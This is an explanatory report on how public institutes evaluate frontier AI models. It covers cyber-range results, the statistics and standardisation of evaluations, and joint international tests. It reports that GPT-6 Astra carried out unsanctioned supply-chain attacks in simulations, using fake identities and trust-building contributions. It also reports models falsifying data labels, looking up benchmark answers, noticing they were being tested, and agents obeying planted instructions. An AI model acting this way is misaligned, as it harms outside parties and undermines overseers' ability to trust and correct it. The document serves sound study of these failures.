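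The model also failed on Cooling Tower, a range built around the computers that run industrial machinery. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so AISI learned little about its skill with industrial equipment. In May, AISI tested a newer version, which completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was better at The Last Ones, but they do show that a model can now complete Cooling Tower too.

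Anthropic had already recognised this danger without AISI. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the company considered the model so dangerous when announcing it that it launched an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. AISI added an outside measurement, which mattered because a developer's claim that its model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises the model.

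Some sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of cyber tests, and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. A later AISI comparison, covered by The Decoder, supports the first point. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview on 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. The second point is weaker, because AISI had claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack poorly defended networks it could already reach. Such attacks could do a good deal of damage without amounting to a catastrophe.

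The clearest consequences were actions the government took. AISI used its results to urge organisations to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs. It also began building harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber-defence agency. In its account, AISI does not mention Anthropic changing the model. Most outsiders could not check the result because Anthropic had held the model back from general release.

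### Zero Energy

The hardest of the new ranges, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, but AISI planted none in Zero Energy and followed many of the practices that security experts recommend.

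AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy range. The table compares their results with those from the older ranges.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
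| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None | – |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra needed about 60% less time and money than its predecessor. One of its runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen before on its ranges. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show how much of this a member of the public could get the models to do.

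OpenAI had again reached the main conclusion first. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it said that it could not rule out the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its own safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra this rating when it released the model in September, and AISI said in December that its results supported the rating for both models.

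Private evaluators had also seen the jump. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, describes how the model exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used software that GPT-5.6 Sol had not identified. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts watched the model break into a browser and an operating system that they considered hardened. AISI's result is closer to OpenAI's view, although a test on one mock network can't establish what a model could do against many real ones.

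After the test, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. The test also became much less useful to AISI, which had expected it to last far longer. If the strongest models succeed every time, AISI can use Zero Energy to compare them only by speed and cost.

### GPT-6 Astra's attacks on software suppliers

The case for an independent evaluator is stronger when its results support a different conclusion from the company's, as happened when AISI tested GPT-6 Astra's behavior.

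During earlier cyber tests, several companies' models had attacked real outsiders without permission, and AISI's *Incident Report* covers a case from its own testing. To test safely whether GPT-6 Astra would do the same, AISI gave it a hard cybersecurity task in an entirely simulated setting, where other language models made up the response to each of its commands. In the scenario, previous attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left the internet on by accident. AISI also turned off the filters that would normally block an attack.

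GPT-6 Astra took malicious actions outside its task in 60 of 499 runs (12%), according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). These included supply-chain attacks on software projects. In some runs, the model created fake identities or first made honest contributions to a project to win its developers' trust. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

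When AISI changed the instructions to explicitly forbid using the internet, the number fell to 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%. A clear instruction helps a great deal, but it may not be enough for a company that runs many agents. At that rate, 10,000 agents in comparable situations would produce about 40 such cases.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, gives a much higher rate than the system card. The two rates may cover different runs, so the difference doesn't show that the model got worse between the two publications.

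OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day GPT-6 Astra was released, described the model as "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning roughly that it stuck more closely to what people had authorised. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models, its monitors raised 34 serious flags for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than either GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

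Both results could be right, because a model can become safer on average but more dangerous in one unusual situation. Ordinary coding work seldom gives a model a reason to attack a software supplier, and AISI designed its scenario to provide one. OpenAI had run a related test, with a vulnerable server planted as bait, and found that GPT-6 Astra rarely attacked the server unless told to. AISI's scenario seems to have brought out behavior that OpenAI's test did not.

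OpenAI published AISI's result for GPT-6 Astra in the system card, but its account of the test had no figures for older models. Readers learned from AISI 25 days later that the model had done worse than its predecessors. This illustrates why an evaluator should be able to publish under its own name.

It is harder to show that the finding changed the product. OpenAI released the model with a new system that monitors customers' agents for unauthorised actions, which may catch some attacks of this kind. However, OpenAI said that its experience of using the model internally had shaped those safeguards, and did not credit AISI's test.

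The finding also has an important weakness, because GPT-6 Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only after correctly identifying a simulation, where nobody can be hurt, the result is much less worrying. But AISI noted that, in real incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before taking out-of-scope actions. AISI was still running experiments on this question when OpenAI released the model.

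Apollo Research, the private evaluator, had three days to test GPT-6 Astra and got more favourable results. In a simulated research job, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo did not treat this as strong evidence of good behaviour because, in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one, the model's reasoning showed awareness that it was being tested.

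AISI also examined how easily people could supervise the model. Developers look for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. AISI estimated that without writing out any reasoning, GPT-6 Astra had a "time horizon" of 30.9 minutes on mathematics problems at 50% reliability, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can do more without written reasoning leaves monitors less to read. AISI warned that the estimate might be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

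This mostly confirmed OpenAI's own tests, which had already shown that the model was becoming harder to monitor. But AISI also found that, on long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that OpenAI's service should have provided were missing. A customer who planned to monitor an agent by reading those summaries would have found large gaps.

### American tests of Chinese models

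In its best-known public evaluation, in September 2025, the American centre compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It did not need DeepSeek's permission, because the company publishes its models' weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and anyone with suitable computers can run them.

The centre found that the best American model solved over 20% more software-engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The security gap was far larger. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that attackers had planted to divert them from their task.

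Private researchers had publicly reported the weak safeguards months earlier. In January 2025, a team that included researchers from Cisco, the networking company, reported that DeepSeek's R1 model had failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts. The government's evaluation was much broader and added a direct comparison with American models.

Critics objected more to the framing than to the jailbreak scores. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The software developer Eric Hartford complained that the centre had produced no evidence of spyware or hidden back doors, and had turned the ordinary weaknesses of openly released models into a security scare. The comparison included one American model with published weights, OpenAI's gpt-oss, which weakens the complaint that the centre compared open models with closed ones.

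Two of the centre's other choices are easier to criticise. It reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did, but a test built around one government's narratives can't show whether a model favours another government's. The centre also found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. That comparison was already out of date when the report came out, because DeepSeek had cut its prices by more than half the day before.

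The later work on Kimi K3 is narrower and looks less political, partly because the British institute worked on it too. In July 2026, the two bodies found that Moonshot AI's model trailed the leading American closed models on cyber ability. That same month, AISI reported that two other recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A politician could truthfully say either that Chinese models are behind or that they are catching up, and the two statements would give the public different impressions.

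Outsiders can check evaluations of open models more easily than the other findings described here, because they can download the same weights and run any public questions, even if the evaluator keeps some of its tests secret. These evaluations have led to fewer fixes. A developer can't patch copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so a bad result is mainly useful for warning them.

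### Why the added value is hard to prove

The strongest evidence that public evaluators make models safer is a documented fix, where a company names the evaluator, describes the flaw and says what it changed. The work on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent comes closest. Announcements of cooperation are much weaker evidence because signing an agreement doesn't make a model safer. This applies to the research agreement with Google DeepMind and the partnership with Microsoft that AISI lists, though both may be valuable.

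Even a documented fix doesn't show how much AISI added. Suppose AISI reports a jailbreak on Monday and the company blocks it on Tuesday. AISI has clearly helped if the company would otherwise have missed it, but if the company's own testers would have found it on Wednesday, AISI has gained the public one day. To measure that, we would need to know what would have happened without AISI, and nobody can release the same model twice to find out.

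Medical researchers deal with this problem by randomly choosing which patients get a treatment. This would be difficult with frontier models because there are only a few important releases a year, they differ greatly from one another, and a government would be reluctant to leave a dangerous model untested for the sake of an experiment. Comparing cooperative companies with those that refuse would not solve the problem either, because the willing companies may have been more careful to begin with.

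Selective publication makes the public record harder to interpret. A company has more reason to publicise a flaw it fixed in a day than one it left alone, and evaluators may not disclose a serious flaw because it is still dangerous. The record could therefore make evaluators look more or less useful than they are.

The company and the evaluator could keep a better record without an experiment if each wrote down the weaknesses it had found, with dates, before comparing notes. Suppose the company has found 20 and the evaluator 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The evaluator has added two. The company caught 8 of the evaluator's 10, which suggests that it catches about 80% of all weaknesses, so there are probably about 25 in total. The two lists together contain 22, so both testers missed about three.

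Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two separate catches. It works less well here because a weakness that is hard for one tester to find is probably hard for the other, so the method would tend to underestimate how many weaknesses both missed. A simple count also gives a trivial flaw the same weight as a disastrous one. The two teams would also have to work separately for a while, even though AISI gets some of its best results by talking to the company's testers and studying the design of its safeguards.

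Sealed lists would also not measure any effect the evaluator has before it starts work. A company that expects AISI to examine its model may search harder for problems beforehand, to avoid embarrassment. A good evaluator would then find fewer new problems each year and look less and less worth the money.

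## Why can two tests of the same model give different results?

In late 2025, a research group that compares AI agents reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. About a week later, the group revised the score to 95%. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the researcher Nicholas Carlini had run the model with different supporting software, which raised the score to 78%. The group then corrected the grading of eight tasks and dropped a ninth that had become impossible.

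A public evaluator can make the same mistakes, and its low score could reassure ministers about a model that is much more capable than they think. Other mistakes raise scores and cause false alarms.

### Different tasks

The choice of tasks can raise or lower a score. The AI Security Institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one area of cybersecurity to another, so we can't infer from failure in one area how much the model could help an attacker in another. Two evaluators can therefore both report on "cyber ability" after measuring quite different skills.

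Two evaluators can also use the same benchmark but not run all the same tasks. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, because of trouble with its infrastructure. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on the full set could be from about 67% to 71%.

### Prompts and tools

Weak elicitation usually makes a model look less able than it is. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) lists some ways to improve it: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it a command line or internet access, generating several answers and picking the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. AISI cites research suggesting these techniques can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times the computing power for training.

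AISI's 2024 lessons add fine-tuning and getting around safeguards to the list, because an evaluator can easily mistake a refusal for inability. When AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts of its own agent tests, it found both refusals and faults in the use of tools. A run that ended because of a faulty tool is little evidence of what the model can do. AISI admitted in 2024 that it was a long way from being able to claim it had found the most a determined user could get out of a model.

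The software around an agent, called a scaffold, gives the model its tools and feeds the results back to it. In the CORE-Bench case, Carlini nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score by replacing the group's own scaffold with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But the older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher with the group's scaffold than with Claude Code. METR (2026) found that neither Claude Code nor OpenAI's Codex beat its default scaffolds when it measured the time horizons of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

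If evaluators use one scaffold for every model, they may handicap some of the models. If they look for the best scaffold for each, they get closer to what an attacker could achieve, but a difference in scores may only show that they worked harder on one model. I don't expect a general solution, because the right amount of effort depends on whether the threat is a novice, who won't build a custom scaffold, or a hostile state, which might.

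Even the hardware used for a test can affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports a gap of 6 percentage points between the best- and worst-resourced set-ups on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. The top models on such benchmarks are often only a few points apart.

In tests of behaviour, changing the wording of the instructions can shift the result in either direction. AISI would have seen almost no malicious actions if it had given GPT-6 Astra only the instructions that banned internet use.

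### A bigger computing budget

Agents use tokens as they reason and act, and evaluators usually cap how many they may use. A low cap understates a model's ability if the model would have succeeded with more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measured the length of cyber tasks that a model has an 80% chance of completing, based on how long the tasks take a human. For the most capable models, this was roughly 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

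Low token caps affect the hardest tasks first, because agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones, its 20-hour mock attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The token cap can also distort how fast models appear to improve, because newer models tend to make better use of a large token budget. AISI's estimate that time horizons double every 4.7 months came from tests capped at 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million, so the earlier estimate probably understated the pace.

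Extra computing power raises scores much more on some tests than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with far more computing power than evaluators normally allow. Average scores rose by about 12 points on both FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects. The gains varied widely between models. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the average gain was only 0.3 points. AISI thinks extra computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

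The gain from a larger token budget also depends on the starting budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the cap from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, another benchmark of software repairs. AISI reports a rise of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens on two software benchmarks, including this one. The two findings are compatible because most of the gain comes at lower budgets. An evaluator can avoid this apparent disagreement by publishing the score at each budget.

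### More tries

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of completing a task on each independent try. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so its chance of at least one success in ten tries is about 97%. One evaluator could report 30% for a single try and another 97% for ten tries, and both would be correct.

A patient attacker who can start again after every failure will succeed more often than the single-try figure suggests, but the ten-try figure is too high for an attacker who will get caught the first time. Calculating the ten-try figure from the single-try figure is valid only if the tries are independent. A model that always solves the same 30 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 70 would also average 30% on a single try, but it would still score 30% after any number of tries. An evaluator therefore has to report results for each task so that others can work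 out how much repeated tries would raise the score.

Results also depend on whether the model receives feedback on its answers. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers in one run. On Humanity's Last Exam, the solve rate rose by 25.2 points between the first submission and the last when the models were told whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 points when they received no feedback. Such feedback is realistic for many cyber attacks, where a hacker can see at once whether a break-in has worked. It is much less realistic for a biological plan whose mistakes might show up only after weeks in a laboratory.

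### Grading mistakes

Bad grading can make a score too high or too low. On CORE-Bench, the automatic grader failed some answers over tiny rounding differences and others because Opus 4.5 had used a correct method the benchmark's designers had not expected. The designers built the test when the best agents scored about 20%, and they missed these problems. Better models tend to expose grading errors, so an old benchmark may become less accurate just as its results begin to matter.

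Other benchmarks have problems like CORE-Bench's. In early 2026, OpenAI audited 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified, choosing problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken.

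*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that AI judges, the models that mark open-ended answers, both pass wrong answers and fail right ones. These errors don't always cancel out. Suppose a judge passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time would score 58%, and nobody would notice a problem, but a model that is right 1% of the time would score about 11%. A judge that seems quite good can therefore produce a result that is mostly error when the test is for a rare and dangerous ability.

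Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the usual error bars leave out how much the results depend on the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. In the paper's safety and ideology examples, the real uncertainty was about two to three times as large as the usual calculation gave. Marking more answers with the same judge makes the problem worse, because the error bars shrink while the judge's bias stays.

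### Leaked answers

A model will score too high if it saw the answers in training or finds them during the test. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix rather than working it out in 63% of its successful runs on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. When Cursor hid the software's change history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

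Cursor had an interest in the comparison because it sells its own model, but that model's score fell even further, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Some of the drop may not be due to cheating, since programmers also use the internet legitimately to read documentation. AISI, a public evaluator, also reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Model versions and human baselines

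Sometimes two tests of "the same model" used different versions of it. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and only the newer one completed the Cooling Tower range. A newer version is usually more capable, but AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set, so an evaluator can't safely assume that a new version will do at least as well as the old one. Results can also differ if one evaluator tests a version without safeguards and another tests the version that customers use.

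Two tests that compare a model with people can give different results because they measure human performance differently. The 2024 lessons from AISI list some of the choices evaluators make: whether the volunteers have internet access, how long they get, how much they know, and whether they have any reason to try hard. A model looks better against bored or unqualified volunteers than against well-paid experts with plenty of time. Errors in the human baseline also distort time horizons. If evaluators think a task takes a person 20 hours when it takes 10, a model that can just manage it will appear to have twice the horizon it should.

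To compare people and agents fairly, evaluators must also measure spending on both in the same units, such as dollars, as METR (2026) pointed out in July. METR assumes that, on most tasks today, returns from extra spending diminish faster for agents than for people. If so, an agent could beat a person when each has $50 to spend and lose when each has $5,000.

### How much can chance explain?

Suppose an evaluator has avoided all these mistakes, and a model passes 60 of 100 tasks. The evaluator cares about the model's success rate on tasks of this kind in general, and a different 100 would have given a somewhat different score. If the tasks are independent, the standard error, which measures the typical size of that chance variation, is

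√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points.

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, from roughly 50% to 70%. If the evaluator repeated the test many times with fresh tasks, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate.

Tasks are often not independent. Perhaps the 100 tasks come in 20 groups of five, with each group set on the same computer network. A model that misunderstands the network may fail all five. If the correlation between results in the same group is 0.5, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor of

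1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3.

The standard error rises to about 8.5 points, and the interval widens to roughly 43% to 77%. The 100 tasks give about as much information as 33 independent ones would.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that this effect can be large. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and accounting for this grouping made the standard error three times as large. Paraphrases of a question also form a group, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats them as one unit when it calculates its uncertainty.

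*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of noise: the model can answer the same question differently each time, and the result depends on which questions were chosen. Repeating the test with the same questions reduces only the first. An evaluator who runs the same 100 questions a thousand times will know very precisely how the model does on those questions, but will learn little more about how it does on others.

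Random variation between runs is still worth reducing. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen. If a company announces a 2-point improvement after one run, the difference may be due to chance.

### Telling two models apart

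Differences between models are harder to measure than most readers of league tables probably realise. Suppose one model's true success rate is 60% and another's is 65%. An evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap (the test's power), and accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference between two equally good models (the significance level). If each model gets its own independent tasks, the number needed per model is

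(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. With 100 tasks per model, the weaker model would come out ahead about one time in five. By the same formula, an evaluator would need about 4,200 independent tasks per model to detect a gap of 2.8 points, the difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in AISI's expert-level cyber tests.

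The evaluator needs fewer tasks if it gives both models the same ones. Some tasks are hard for every model, and using the same tasks for both largely removes this source of luck from the difference between their scores. If the correlation between the two models' results is 0.5, the number of tasks needed falls by half, to about 735. Wang's measurements, which cover more than 100,000 pairs of models, suggest that a reduction of this size is typical.

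Combining shared tasks with repeated tries can help even more. Wang calculates that this lowers the smallest detectable difference on a 164-question coding benchmark from 11 points to between 2 and 4. An evaluator needs access to both models to do this.

League tables that compare many models can also show differences that are due only to chance. Ten models make 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, testing each pair at a 5% significance level would produce about two false differences on average. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that corrects for this by adjusting the results for every comparison made, including any that a researcher leaves out of the report.

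### How optstop decides when to stop

This repetition is expensive. A suite of 200 benchmarks with 1,000 questions each and five tries per question needs a million calls to the model. Evaluators usually fix the number of tries in advance, so they may keep testing easy cases after the answer is clear and run out of money for the uncertain ones. AISI's free tool optstop instead checks during the test whether more data would be useful. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) explains how it works.

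After each batch of results, optstop calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the true success rate with a stated probability (97% by default), given the data and the statistical model's assumptions. It then applies two rules.

- **Precision:** stop if the interval is narrower than a width chosen in advance. A width of 5 percentage points means an estimate good to about 2.5 points either way.
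- **Stabilisation:** stop if the interval has almost ceased to shrink, since more tries would then add cost and little else.

The tool applies these rules to repeated tries at one task and to groups of tasks, such as all the results for one model on one benchmark. If neither rule ends testing early, it continues to the planned limit. Success rates near 50% take the most tries to measure. A rate of 95% takes only about a fifth as many for the same precision.

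Stopping a test early is riskiest when the success rate is very low. A model that succeeds on average once in 100 tries has about a 60% chance of failing 50 times in a row, and an evaluator who stopped there might report that it lacked the ability. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, so that testing continues for longer.

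Researchers can fool themselves by stopping a test as soon as they like the result. The stopping rules in the tool optstop make this harder because they depend on how precise the estimate is, and the tool records the reason for each stop. Evaluators also have to put the tasks in random order, because if the easy ones came first, the tool might stop before it reached the hard ones.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, most with 200 tasks and ten tries at each. In every setting, the test ran to the end while the tool recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the tries. The scores at those points differed from the full results by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 points at most. AISI's *Optimal stopping* recommends running the tool this way, in "shadow mode", to evaluators who want to check the savings before relying on them.

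These good results come from public benchmarks such as MATH and WritingBench, not from long cyber attacks, where each attempt costs far more and evaluators plan fewer attempts. Pilditch also warns that a narrow interval may not be accurate. In one simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Optstop also deals only with chance. If a broken tool makes a model fail every task, the evaluator will still reach the wrong answer, though at lower cost.

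### What a shared protocol could settle

Two evaluators could eliminate some of these differences by agreeing on a common protocol. Others would remain because the evaluators want to know different things.

| Source of difference | Usual effect on the score | What a shared protocol could do |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Either way | Fix the list, though different threats need different tasks |
| Prompts and tools | Weak ones lower measured ability | Set a minimum effort; the best set-up still varies by model |
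| Computing budget | A low cap lowers it | Remove the difference by reporting scores at several agreed budgets |
| Number of tries | More tries raise it | Remove the difference by reporting single-try and repeated-try results |
| Grading | Either way | Remove most of it with one grader, checked against experts |
| Leaked answers | Raise it | Reduce it with secret questions and sealed systems |
| Model version | Either way | Remove it by naming the exact version and its safeguards |
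| Human baseline | Weak volunteers flatter the model | Fix who takes part, for how long and with what tools |
| Chance | Either way | Reduce it with more tasks, and report what is left |

Evaluators have no good reason to disagree about the model's version, the grading or the size of the error bars. But their results should differ if one asks what a novice could do with the public product and another asks what a hostile state could do with the safeguards removed. Requiring both to use the same budget and tools would make their scores match, but at least one of them would then be answering the wrong question.

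Evaluators can also agree because they share a mistake. The 42% for Opus 4.5 came from a scaffold that the CORE-Bench group had standardised to compare models fairly. Other evaluators using the same protocol would probably have got a similar score and also underestimated the model.

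## What could be standardised, and who is writing the standards?

A standard for AI evaluation could cover the software, the test procedure, what gets reported, the pass mark, and the competence of the tester. People who call for "standards" often don't say which of these they mean, and progress on them has been very uneven. Evaluators in several countries already share software. They also have written procedures and reporting checklists, most of them voluntary and many still in draft. Companies mostly set their own pass marks for dangerous abilities, and accreditation of those who test frontier models has barely begun.

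### Building a test in Inspect

Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) free framework for writing and running evaluations. AISI's *Fourth progress report* announced in May 2024 that the institute had made the software open source. An evaluator writes a "task", which AISI describes as a combination of a dataset, a solver and a scorer.

The dataset is a list of questions, each with a target, which is either the right answer or guidance for the grader. One example from the UK AI Security Institute tests whether a model can keep track of what the people in a story know. Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to a pantry, and the model has to say where she will look for it. The target is "pantry".

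The solver gets an answer from the model. A simple solver sends the question once, while a more elaborate one might ask the model to reason step by step and then criticise its own draft. For a cyber task, the solver is usually an agent that works over many turns. The evaluator gives it tools, such as a command line inside a sealed-off virtual machine.

The scorer compares the answer with the target. Evaluators often use a second model to grade answers that vary in wording, because a cheaper search for the word "pantry" would also pass a model that wrote "anywhere but the pantry". Inspect saves the questions, replies, tool calls, scores and settings in a log. A colleague who doubts a result can read the log to see what went wrong, and can often re-score the saved answers without paying to rerun the model.

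The UK AI Security Institute offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations for Inspect. A London non-profit maintains the collection and, according to Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals*, accepts code changes only from contributors it has approved in advance.

Two evaluators who run the same version of an Inspect task with the same settings will ask the same questions and mark the answers the same way. Their logs will also have the same format, so each can check the other's work. But Inspect leaves the important choices to the evaluator, including the token limit, the tools, the number of tries and the version of the model, so two teams can both use Inspect and still get very different scores.

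### Three joint tests and why the results differed

Public evaluators have tried to agree on methods by testing the same models together through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US launched the network in November 2024. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explained the change as a renewed focus on measurement.

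The network has published three joint exercises.

| Date | Institutes in the lead | Models | What the tests covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, and knowledge in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Safeguards in ten languages; cyber tasks for Mistral Large |
| July 2025 | Singapore, UK | Two unnamed models in each half | Agents given fraud and data-leak tasks in nine languages; agents given capture-the-flag tasks |

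The 2024 pilot used easy public benchmarks because its purpose was to compare methods. All three institutes showed Llama eight worked examples of school maths problems and asked it to reason step by step, but Singapore got a score of 89.9% and the United States 96.4%. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reports in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* that the teams shared their code and logs and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. Once they had removed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, compared with 94.8% for Britain.

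Debugging could not close the gap between the teams' scores on the reading test. The American team refined detailed instructions and asked the model to reason before answering, and Llama scored 82.7 out of 100. With basic instructions and no request to reason, it scored 77.5 in Singapore's test and 73.3 in Britain's. None of these scores is wrong, and someone has to decide whether the test should represent a determined user or a casual one before any of these methods can become the standard.

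In the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. A model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grading. The automated results looked fairly similar across languages. But *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) reported that human reviewers disagreed with the automated results in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes one kind of answer that is hard to grade. In Malay, Kiswahili and some other languages, a model would open with a warning and then give part of the harmful instructions.

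The third exercise was harder still because it tested agents. In the half that Singapore led, two models each received 156 tasks per language, with simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests that exposed the model to a trap, such as a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. On average, one model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the other in about 23%.

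Those figures depend heavily on the grader. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that the two AI judges disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. If an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, people marked it as a failure, but some AI judges passed it because the agent had not finished. Translation could also stop a tool from working if translators changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool.

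The Farsi results show how a weak model can look like a safe one. One model leaked sensitive information less often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that studied the transcripts thought the model was just worse at following the attackers' instructions in Farsi, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved.

In the cyber half, institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models on public capture-the-flag tasks. One task told the agent to use "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's.

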